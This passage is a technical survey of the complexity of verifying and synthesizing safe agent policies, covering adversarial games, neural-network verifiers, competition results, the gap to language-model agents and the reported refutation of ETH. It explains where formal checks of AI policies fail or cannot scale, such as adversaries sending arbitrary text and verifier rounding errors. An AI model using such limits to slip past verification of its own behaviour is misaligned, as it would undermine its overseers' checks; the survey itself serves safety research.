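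The proof uses a game on a small graph to check a quantified formula one clause at a time. The graph is too small to record the values the players choose for the variables. But the adversary needs all its memory states to choose its values once, so it has to repeat the same values for every clause. If the agent changes one of its values, the adversary's program can detect this and end the game with a win for the adversary. Every play ends after a fixed number of moves with a win for one side, so the hardness also holds when the agent's goal is only to avoid losing.

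Verifying a policy is easier than designing one, because a k-state program that defeats the policy is a short proof that it fails. Design also becomes easier if the agent can always experiment without ruining its prospects. Deciding whether an environment allows this is coNP-complete.

### Agents that see only part of the state

Suppose the agent sees 40 of 100 variables but remembers everything it has seen. Both classes stay the same over a polynomial horizon. The checker can still replay a failing run, because it can read the variables the agent can't see. The search for a policy branches on the agent's observations instead of the adversary's moves. For each sequence of observations, it also has to determine whether any hidden moves that fit the sequence lead to a bad state. This is an NP problem, so a program can solve it with polynomial memory.

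An agent that observes nothing needs only a list of actions, which lowers the complexity of synthesis to Σ2P. Plans that may branch on an observation at most k times fall between these extremes. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* cites a result by Blai Bonet that places such plans at higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy as k grows. Each extra branch adds two quantifiers, "for every observation" and "there is a continuation".

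Over longer runs, hidden information makes synthesis much harder. The same paper reports that planning with partial observation and uncertain outcomes is complete for 2-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2ⁿ) steps. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) cites results showing that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete if the agent observes nothing and its actions are deterministic. In that case, the agent is uncertain about its starting state. If it knew that state, it could calculate every later one, and the problem would be Bylander's PSPACE-complete problem.

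Hidden information has this effect because it lets a small environment check a computation that uses exponentially large memory. Suppose the agent has to write out the successive memory contents of a machine with 2ⁿ cells. At the start, the adversary secretly picks one cell, and the environment stores its address in n bits. The run reaches a bad state if the agent ever gets that cell wrong. Since the agent doesn't know which cell was picked, the only safe policy is to write every cell correctly. If the agent could see the adversary's choice, it would only have to get that cell right.

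### Several agents with goals of their own

Other agents may have goals that only sometimes conflict with the first agent's. Theorists usually analyse such systems by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Verification means checking whether given policies form an equilibrium, and synthesis means deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which a chosen set of agents, and no others, reach their goals. An equilibrium can be unsafe, because the agents' policies may lead to a bad state if none of them gains by avoiding it.

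Rajasekaran and Vardi show that deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is P-complete when the input lists every transition and EXPTIME-complete when a circuit computes the transitions. The two-player safety game has the same complexity in both cases, and the equilibrium problem includes such games. If an agent that misses its goal tries a different policy, the others must be able to keep it from the goal, which is a safety game with that agent as the adversary. Checking whether given policies form an equilibrium is PSPACE-complete for circuits, even with a single agent.

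The P-completeness result is less useful when there are many agents, because an algorithm that is polynomial in the length of the list is exponential in the number of agents. With 20 agents and two actions each, the list needs 2²⁰ rows, over a million, for every state. The length of the list also explains an apparent conflict with a 2015 paper in which Bouyer and colleagues called nearly the same problem NP-complete. Their hardness proof used games in which only one agent's action matters at a time, and such games have much shorter descriptions.

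In *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2025), outcomes are random and the input gives the horizon in binary, so runs can be exponentially long. An equilibrium always exists in these games, but checking whether given policies form one is EXPTIME-complete. Checking for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every agent's policy must remain its best response after any history, is in PSPACE. The stronger condition is easier to check because a checker can test each decision separately, holding the rest of the policies fixed. For a Nash equilibrium, it must work out the best an agent could achieve through a series of changes, and each step of that calculation depends on the one before.

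### Table of classes

In the table, explicit environments have explicit policies, and environments given as circuits have policies that are circuits with polynomial memory. Verification is coNP-hard even in an explicit environment if the policy is a program that reads the whole history. "Succinct" covers both circuits and history-dependent rules. The agent sees the full state unless otherwise noted, and in synthesis the policy may be any size. In probabilistic settings, "safe" means the risk stays within an exact threshold.

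| Environment | Length of runs | Verification | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, deterministic | any | in NL | NL-complete |
| Explicit, adversary | any | NL-complete | P-complete |
| Explicit, known probabilities | no limit | in P | P-complete |
| Explicit, adversary picks probabilities from rectangular sets | no limit | in P | in NP and coNP |
| The same, with loss measured against the best policy for each model | no limit | coNP-hard | Σ2P-complete for deterministic memoryless policies if there are no cycles |
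| Explicit, adversary with k memory states | no limit | in coNP | PSPACE-hard |
| Succinct, deterministic | polynomial | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Succinct, adversary, full or partial observation | polynomial | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Succinct, known probabilities | polynomial | PP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Circuit, deterministic | exponential or no limit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
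| Circuit, adversary or known probabilities | exponential or no limit | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Circuit, adversary, partial observation | no limit | PSPACE-complete | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| History-dependent rule, adversary | exponential | coNEXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| History-dependent rule, adversary | no limit | undecidable | undecidable |
| Circuit, several agents, Nash equilibrium | no limit | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
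| Explicit, several agents and chance, Nash equilibrium | exponential | EXPTIME-complete | always exists |
| Explicit, several agents and chance, subgame perfect equilibrium | exponential | in PSPACE | always exists |

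## When the policy is a neural network

Checking whether a trained network is safe is coNP-complete if networks of its kind can evaluate any Boolean formula without being much larger than the formula. Ordinary networks can do this because their units can act as logic gates.

### Logic gates from ReLUs

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. It outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(a) = max(0, a). When x and y are 0 or 1, three short expressions reproduce the logic gates:

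| Gate | Expression | x=0, y=0 | x=0, y=1 | x=1, y=0 | x=1, y=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x AND y | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x OR y | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NOT x | 1 − x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An AND gate takes one ReLU. An OR gate also takes one, because the next unit's weights can do the subtraction, and a NOT gate takes none for the same reason. A circuit of 10,000 gates therefore becomes a network of at most 10,000 ReLUs, plus some that pass values unchanged from layer to layer. Such a network can evaluate a formula on the adversary's bits and choose the bad action if the formula is true. The coNP-hardness proof requires nothing more of a policy.

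Many networks take real numbers as inputs, such as sensor readings or pixel brightness, so an adversary can pick values between 0 and 1. No true-or-false assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "y1 or y2", "not y1 or y2", "y1 or not y2" and "not y1 or not y2". But at y1 = y2 = ½, the two terms in each clause add up to 1, so all four OR gates output 1 and the network evaluates the formula as true.

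Guy Katz and colleagues tried to rule out such inputs in 2017, when they presented the verifier Reluplex and argued that finding a bad input is NP-complete. For each input x, they computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), with a small ε, and accepted x only if the result was between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that this test excludes nothing. With ε = 0.1, for example, x = ½ gives 0 and passes. They instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

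### Finding one bad input

The problem in these papers is to decide whether any permitted input to a network produces a bad output in a single pass. Each instance consists of the network, a list of linear inequalities defining the permitted inputs, and another defining the bad outputs.

The claim that this problem is in NP also needed a better proof. Katz and colleagues proposed to guess a bad input and run the network on it, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they gave no reason why any bad input should have a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess, for each ReLU, whether its sum is positive. With these signs fixed, every unit either passes on its sum or outputs 0, so the whole network is a linear function. Linear programming can then find a bad input that matches the guess, or show that there is none, in polynomial time. Any input it finds has a description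 of polynomial length, which fills the gap in Katz and colleagues' argument. Finding a bad input is therefore NP-complete, and confirming that none exists is coNP-complete.

The same proof yields an algorithm, which solves one linear program for each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ patterns, so checking a network with 20 takes at most about a million linear programs. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each of these networks has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

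Simple architectures don't remove the difficulty, as the two authors first showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). One hidden layer is enough. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, they build a network with 2n + m ReLUs and the output

Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the terms in clause j)

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, which it reaches only if every input is 0 or 1. Each violated clause then lowers the output by 1. The output can therefore equal n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The problem stays NP-hard even when the weights and constants take only three values (0, one positive number and one negative number), so rounding a network's weights very coarsely doesn't make the network easy to check in general.

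### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network has a memory because, at each step, its recurrent layers combine the new input with their own output from the step before. Over T steps it computes the same function as an ordinary network with T copies of each layer, so finding a bad input sequence of polynomial length is still NP-complete. If the length is unlimited and the network calculates with exact fractions, the problem is undecidable. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that such a network can simulate any computer program by storing any amount of data in the digits of a fraction.

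Language models are transformers, which read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use attention layers to combine information from different positions. Attention involves exponentials, so a transformer is not linear even after every ReLU is fixed, and the linear-programming argument fails. But it is simpler to prove that deciding whether a bad prompt of polynomial length exists is in NP. Tokens are discrete and computers store weights with fixed precision, so processing such a prompt amounts to evaluating a circuit. A bad prompt is therefore a short proof that we can check by running the model.

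The problem is hard even for a very small transformer. If each position in the prompt holds one bit, an attention layer that averages over all positions can collect the n bits in one vector, and a single layer of ReLUs can then count the violated clauses. The tokens are already bits, so the construction doesn't need to force the inputs to be binary. The complexity class stays the same if the model writes a polynomial number of tokens before it acts.

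### A network that acts repeatedly

A policy network acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) models this loop with a set of states, a function that gives the agent's observation in each state, and a transition rule that gives the set of states that may follow an action. The states are lists of real numbers, and the transition rule must be linear or have a close linear approximation.

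In 2020, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues proved two results about verifying agents controlled by neural networks without memory. The specifications are formulas of CTL, a logic that can express "on some run" and "on every run". Verification is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME when the formulas concern only a bounded number of steps, and undecidable without that bound.

Both bounded classes are above coNP because CTL formulas, like those of Coalition Logic, can be nested to describe a whole game. A counterexample may also have to describe a tree of runs from one starting state, which can be exponentially large. Plain safety only requires that no run contain a bad state. A failing run of polynomial length still has a short proof, which lists the active ReLUs and the adversary's choice of linear rule at each step. Linear programming can then find the numerical values. So the safety problem remains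 coNP-complete in this setting.

Checking safety over runs of unlimited length is undecidable for the same reason as with recurrent networks. The policy has no memory, but it can store unlimited data in the environment's real-valued state. On a computer with fixed precision, the network and its environment form a circuit, and the problem is PSPACE-complete.

The obvious way to check a loop is to unroll it, chaining together one copy of the network and the transition rule for each step. The problem grows linearly with the number of steps, but the number of possible activation patterns can grow exponentially. A policy with 128 ReLUs has up to 2¹²⁸ patterns on a single pass, about 3 × 10³⁸. Over 20 steps, the chain has 2,560 ReLUs and up to 2²⁵⁶⁰ patterns, about 10⁷⁷⁰.

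Recurrent policies can make this worse. If a tool converts the policy into an ordinary network separately for each step, step t needs t copies of the recurrent layers, so a run of 20 steps needs 210 copies in total. Hosseini and Lomuscio avoid this by carrying forward a description of every memory state the previous step could produce. They also give a test for unlimited runs. It computes every action the policy might take in a safe state, over all input sequences, and checks that each such action leads from every safe state to a safe state. If so, the policy is safe forever. A safe policy can still fail the test, because the test may combine a state with an action that the policy would never take there.

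### Mixed-integer encoding

One way to search the patterns is to turn the whole question into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU's sum a always lies between −M and M. The encoding introduces the output y, a second number s and a switch z that must be 0 or 1:

- y − s = a, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- y ≤ M(1 − z)
- s ≤ Mz

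If z = 0, then s must be 0, so y = a and the unit is active. If z = 1, then y must be 0 and a = −s, so the unit is inactive. The inequalities for the permitted inputs and bad outputs complete the program. A solver first lets every z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If that program has no solution, there is no bad input. If the solver finds a solution in which some z is a fraction, it tries z = 0 and z = 1 separately and repeats the process for each case.

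Sälzer and Lange note that the encoding needs a finite M for every unit, which is guaranteed only if every input has a lower and an upper limit. A needlessly large M also slows the computation, because the first linear program then excludes almost nothing.

### Bound propagation with branching

Bound propagation starts from the permitted range of each input and bounds the value of every unit, layer by layer. Its simplest form stores only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. If x lies between 0 and 1, then ReLU(½ − x) and ReLU(x − ½) each lie between 0 and ½, so this method gives an upper bound of 1 on their sum. The true maximum is ½, because the two units are never positive together.

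Better tools keep bounds that are linear functions of the inputs. When a lies between −½ and ½, ReLU(a) is at most (a + ½)/2. The two units are therefore at most (1 − x)/2 and x/2, so their sum is at most ½.

When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits it into cases. It has to do this for the four contradictory clauses. In the network with one hidden layer, these clauses would be satisfiable only if the output could reach 1. Linear bounds can't rule that out before the split, because at y1 = y2 = ½ they allow the first sum to be 1 and every violation to be 0.

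Suppose the tool splits the problem at y1 = ½. In the upper half, the two clauses with "not y1" have violations of at least y1 − y2 and y1 + y2 − 1, which add up to 2y1 − 1. The first sum is at most (y1 − ½) + ½ = y1. The output is then at most y1 − (2y1 − 1) = 1 − y1, which is at most ½ because y1 is at least ½. The lower half works the same way, so two cases are enough, whereas trying all assignments would take four.

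The number of cases can still double with each split, but only unstable units need splitting. A unit is unstable if its sum can be positive for one permitted input and negative for another. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, gives the complexity of computing exactly which inputs lead to a given set of outputs as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of unstable units. A large network can therefore be easy to check for tiny input changes, which leave most units stable, while a much smaller one is hard to check over a wide range of inputs.

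### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction avoids unrolling by grouping states. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, adapted it to policy networks. The method works as follows:

1. Choose some predicates, which are simple statements about a state such as "x ≥ y". States that agree on all predicates form a group.
2. For two groups A and B and an action, ask a solver whether A contains a state in which the policy chooses that action and which the action can turn into a state in B. If so, draw an arrow from A to B.
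3. Starting from the groups that contain start states, follow the arrows. If they never lead to a group with a bad state, the policy is safe.

Suppose x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 5, states with x < y are bad, and one action can lower x by 1 whenever x ≥ y. Without a policy, there is an arrow from the good group to the bad one, because the action can take x from 1 to 0 when y = 1. But if the network only lowers x when x > y, the solver finds no good state where this action leads to a bad one. If the other actions also keep x at or above y, the policy is safe for runs of any length.

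Each solver query contains one copy of the network, no matter how long the runs are. But each added predicate can double the number of groups, and using too few predicates produces false alarms, because a path of arrows may join states that no single run connects.

The queries also take a lot of computation. A general-purpose solver was far too slow, so Vinzent and colleagues first let the whole-number variables take fractional values, which allowed them to use Marabou, a solver specialized in ReLU networks. If Marabou returns a fractional value such as x = 2.4, they run it again twice, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3.

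### Experiments on learned policies

Vinzent and colleagues trained policies for four kinds of planning task. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLUs, and each verification run had limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. For comparison, they also unrolled the policies step by step. The table gives the longest runs that unrolling checked within these limits:

| Task | 16 units per layer | 32 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
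|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 12 steps | 11 | 7 |
| Stacking 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Stacking 8 blocks, costs ignored | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle, costs ignored | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8-puzzle, with costs | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Loading a truck to cross a bridge | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Unrolling did find failures that occur within a few steps. On the racetrack, it found a three-step crash in 37 seconds for the smallest network and 317 seconds for the largest. In the truck task, finding a one-step failure took 57 seconds for a network with 16 units per layer and 5.7 hours for one with 32.

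Predicate abstraction did much better on the blocks, where it proved the policies safe from every start state once it had all the predicates that don't concern costs. In the 8-puzzle it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states safe. On the racetrack it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, and by then the grouping no longer saved anything. Enumerating the states took less than a second on the racetrack but ran out of memory on all the other tasks.

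Verifying an environment sometimes took less computation with a fixed policy than with no policy. The network makes each query harder, but it also rules out most actions, so fewer groups are reachable.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, a later study by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues in the same group, left out the 8-puzzle because its neural policies never reached the goal. The earlier proofs for the puzzle were correct, but the policies they covered were useless for solving it.

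Jain and colleagues trained sets of decision trees to imitate neural policies. On their tasks, which included a robot that must not drive into walls and a logistics problem from the aircraft maker Airbus, the trees performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives the same value throughout each box, which suits a specialized solver. Changing the form of the policy can therefore help more than improving the checker for small planning tasks.

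### What the best tools can handle

Tools that verify single passes through a network compete every year. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 additional sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The next competition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets with 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 percent, with proofs for 1,982 and bad inputs for the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

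Results for the winner on some of the sets show how uneven the difficulty is:

| Problem set | Network | Proved | Bad input found | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 300 ReLUs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 128 ReLUs | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Random 3-SAT formulas built into networks | up to 100 inputs | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Image recognition (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
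| Image classifiers trained for robustness | convolutional networks | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within 116 seconds per problem. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the competition, but its problems cover only small changes to a given picture, sometimes to a single pixel. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign problems. The organizers chose 36 of the 60 robustness problems from those that α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds to solve or had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds, so the 22 failures don't reflect typical difficulty.

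Two sets concern controllers in a loop. Each combines the policy, a model of the system it controls and a function that marks a region of states into one network, and the tools must check whether the system behaves as required throughout that region. In one set, the region must contain no bad state and the system must never leave it, so one check covers runs of any length. These networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and 2 to 6 state variables, and three tools solved all 12 problems. The other set, whose networks have 275 parameters, concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and no other tool solved more than 9. The model of the drone is itself a small trained network, so the proofs apply to the real drone only as far as that network predicts its flight correctly.

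Verifiers also make mistakes. One set in the competition contains bad inputs that its designers hid from the usual search methods. On this set, NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received penalties for 8 answers, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the competition. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a computer rounds after every operation. An output very close to the limit can therefore be acceptable in the proof but not when the computer runs the network.

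### The distance to a language-model agent

Of the networks in the competition, the sentence classifiers come closest to processing language. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that takes this list as input. For each sentence, the developers generated paraphrases, treated their lists as points in 30-dimensional space, and drew a box around them. A proof covers every point in the box, including many that correspond to no sentence, but it doesn't cover paraphrases whose points fall outside the box.

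*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bound propagation to all of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to check whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. Some of its certificates were wrong, so the bounds include a safety factor. Raising this factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the errors that tests had found, but also reduced the share of certified cases from 54 to 40 percent for changes of up to 0.002. Because tests determined the factor, a certificate is strong evidence but not a proof. The changes are also much smaller than those caused by replacing one word with another.

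Unrolling a language-model agent is a far larger problem. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 11,000 nonlinear units each, and the agent writes 500 tokens at each of 1,000 steps. Unrolling the run gives about 1.8 × 10¹¹ units, not counting attention or the text that the agent reads. The largest block-stacking policy that Vinzent and colleagues unrolled had 128 units, and they completed four steps, or 512 units, in 12 hours. Newer solvers are much faster, but almost certainly not by a factor of several hundred million.

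Even with faster solvers, a verifier would need a formal description of the environment and its bad states. In the block-stacking task, the rules fit in a short file, and a state is bad if too many blocks are on the table. But an agent that operates a computer deals with an operating system, websites and people who answer its emails. Nobody has written a transition rule for all this, or an inequality that is true exactly when an email misleads its reader.

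One could model everything outside the agent as an adversary that may send any text. This model is short to state and covers every attack that arrives as text. But with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ possible messages of 1,000 tokens, and the policy counts as unsafe if any of them leads to a bad action, even one that no person or website would ever send. A narrower model of the adversary would exclude such messages, but the proof would then not apply if one arrived.

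Some parts of the environment have exact descriptions, such as the list of files that a sandbox lets the agent change. If the sandbox blocks every other change, the files outside the list are safe whatever the network outputs, so a proof of their safety doesn't need to analyze the network.

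## What completeness does and does not say about running time

Verifying a neural network is coNP-complete, yet the best tool in the 2026 competition settled 94 percent of its problems. Both facts can hold because completeness says less about running time than people often assume. They use it to support four different claims:

- Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.
- No algorithm solves every case in polynomial time if P differs from NP (or, for synthesis, if P differs from PSPACE).
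- Every algorithm needs exponential time on some cases.
- Typical cases are hard.

Completeness supports only the first two. A polynomial-time verifier would let us solve every problem in NP and coNP in polynomial time, including thousands that people have tried to solve efficiently for half a century. Their failures are therefore evidence that no such verifier exists.

Saying that a problem requires exponential time is a much stronger claim than saying that it has no polynomial-time algorithm, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential, such as 2^√n and n^(log n). For n = 1,000, these are about 3 × 10⁹ and 10³⁰ steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

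A complete problem need not take exponential time. The environments for the policy "always wait" each contain a formula. If we add comments to each environment's description until its length is squared, verification remains coNP-complete, because adding the comments takes polynomial time. But a description of a million characters now has only 1,000 characters of content, so its formula has at most 1,000 variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^√L steps for a description of length L. With more padding, the exponent can be any small power of L.

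A proof that satisfiability needs exponential time would also prove that P differs from NP. A journal article claimed to give such a proof, but Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article's argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

Completeness also doesn't determine how common hard cases are. A random 3-SAT formula with three clauses per variable almost certainly has a satisfying assignment, and one with six almost certainly has none. The threshold is about 4.27 clauses per variable. Away from it, guessing from this ratio alone gives the right answer for nearly every random formula. An inspector couldn't accept such a guess as a safety check, because it proves nothing about the particular formula. Even close to the threshold, random formulas may be easier than the worst ones. *Results on a Super Strong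 Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Vyas and Williams, 2020) gives an algorithm that solves random formulas with long clauses faster than any method then known for the worst case.

Trained policies are not random formulas, so these results don't show whether a typical trained policy is easy or hard to check.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Until October 2026, researchers who wanted exponential lower bounds usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on some formulas with n variables. The strong version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, where each clause joins k variables or their negations. Under SETH, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments as k grows.

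The known algorithms took exponential time, which is consistent with the hypothesis. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307ⁿ)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gave the fastest known running time in August 2026 as about 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables. For 100 variables, that is roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps, far fewer than the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible assignments.

OpenAI refuted both versions with an algorithm that works for every fixed k. Its running time is 2 to the power n·(log log n)/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent and a polynomial factor outside it. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm for it on October 16 without human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. Both algorithms are deterministic, count the satisfying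 assignments, and have computer-checked proofs.

The evidence for ETH had always been weaker than the evidence for P ≠ NP. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier about why he believed various hardness assumptions. He could support P ≠ NP with the theorem that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP, but for ETH he had only the record of failed attempts and his own opinion, and he wished for a similar theorem. By the time he published the note, AI systems had refuted three of his four favourite assumptions, all within a month.

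Whether P equals NP remains open. Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity that an algorithm would have to solve 3-SAT within 2^(n^c) steps for every c > 0 to bring every NP problem below exponential time, and the new algorithm doesn't come close. He had written in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's solutions to 372 other open problems, released earlier that month, also did not bring the question closer to an answer.

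### Lower bounds that lost their support

Under ETH, a completeness proof can give an exponential lower bound if its reduction does not enlarge the problem much. The reduction to verifying "always wait" meets this condition because it turns a formula with n variables into an environment in which the adversary picks n bits. Verification therefore takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some c > 0 under ETH, and under SETH no verifier can be much faster than replaying all 2ⁿ lists of moves.

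Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, points out that the refutation removes the hypothesis behind every lower bound of this kind. Some of these bounds are now false, while others have only lost their argument and may still be true:

| Problem | Lower bound | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting while the adversary sets the n variables of a 3-SAT formula | 2ᶜⁿ for some c > 0 | ETH | false |
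| The same with k variables per clause | close to 2ⁿ for large k | SETH | false |
| Any policy and environment given as circuits, with n adversary bits | close to 2ⁿ | SETH | open |
| A network with one hidden layer of r ReLUs | 2ᶜʳ for some c > 0 | ETH | open |
| An adversary that makes k choices among N options | N to a power proportional to k | ETH | open |

The bound for neural networks came from Sälzer and Lange's construction, which uses 2n + m ReLUs for a formula with n variables and m clauses. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane had shown that it is enough to consider formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n. The number of ReLUs is then also proportional to n, so ETH implies that checking such a network takes time exponential in its number of ReLUs.

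The bound for k choices uses cliques, which are groups of nodes in a network with a link between every pair. The agent waits while the adversary names k of the N nodes, and the run ends in the bad state if those nodes form a clique. Waiting is therefore safe exactly when the network has no clique of size k. Checking this by replaying every list of k nodes takes Nᵏ replays, which is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 nodes and k = 5. Under ETH, no algorithm for finding cliques can reduce the exponent from k to something that grows more slowly than k, such as √k, so the same limit applies to verifying that waiting is safe.

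The completeness results never relied on ETH, and neither did the theorem that synthesis over exponentially long runs has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Gasarch suggests on the blog Computational Complexity replacing ETH with the weaker hypothesis that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. Like ETH, this would imply a bound of the same form for every NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, possibly with a smaller c, because a reduction that squares the input size only halves c. If the bound held with c = ½, the worst case for 10,000 adversary bits would take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

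### Why the new algorithm seldom helps a verifier

To use a 3-SAT algorithm, a verifier must turn the policy and environment into a formula. The standard translation uses one variable for each gate, so a policy of s gates that runs for T steps gives about sT variables, plus those for the environment. Only a small share of these variables are the adversary's bits, and those bits determine the rest, which record the gates' outputs.

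For a policy of 10,000 gates, an environment of 5,000 gates and a horizon of 20, the formula has about 300,000 variables. If the unknown constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the new algorithm takes about 2^294,000 steps. If the adversary supplies 8 bits per step, replaying every possible list of the adversary's moves takes only 2^160 runs.

The new bound beats replay only if the adversary supplies almost one bit for every gate. The environments for "always wait" with a 3-SAT formula come close enough to this ratio. A language model uses far more gates per bit. Processing a prompt of 1,000 GPT-2 tokens, which contains about 15,600 bits, takes roughly 10¹¹ multiplications, or more than six million per bit, and each multiplication takes many gates.

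Other NP problems have the same difficulty. Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that the algorithm does not improve on the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because the reduction to 3-SAT creates too many variables. He also reports that Bernardo Subercaseaux extended the gain from formulas to programs. If a Turing machine can check a guessed answer in T steps, a deterministic algorithm can solve the problem in at most 2 to the power T·(log log T)³/√(log T) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. For verification, T is the length of the whole replay, so this too improves on exhaustive search only when the replay takes only slightly longer than reading the adversary's moves.

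For circuits, the translation gives a subexponential bound when the number of gates is at most proportional to the number of inputs, but it does not improve on exhaustive search for polynomial-size circuits in general. Ryan Williams proved in 2010 that if an algorithm beats exhaustive search on polynomial-size circuits by more than any polynomial factor, then some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits.

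The new algorithms don't handle alternating quantifiers, so they barely speed up synthesis. One could try every setting of the outer variables and use one of them on the last block, the final run of choices by one player. In a game with strictly alternating bits, that block contains a single variable. When the question is whether any weights make a network safe, the last block is the adversary's list of moves, and one would still have to try every setting of the weights.

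Even where the bound improves on exhaustive search, it does so only for formulas too large to write down. Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, whereas the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms.

### Arguments that safe AI is unverifiable

Several recent papers use complexity theory to argue that nobody can verify a powerful AI system. Yao claims that verification stays coNP-complete even if the inspector tolerates some errors, but the proof requires the tolerated share of unsafe inputs to be below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits. That tolerance permits no errors, because one unsafe input out of 2ᵐ is already a share of 2⁻ᵐ.

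Yao argues that high-stakes systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion and that this falls inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The theorem implies the opposite, because its threshold falls as the number of input bits, m, grows. At m = 30 the threshold is 2⁻³⁰, which is already less than one in a billion, so the theorem covers that tolerance only for policies with at most 29 input bits. Those policies have no more than 537 million inputs, and a computer can test them all.

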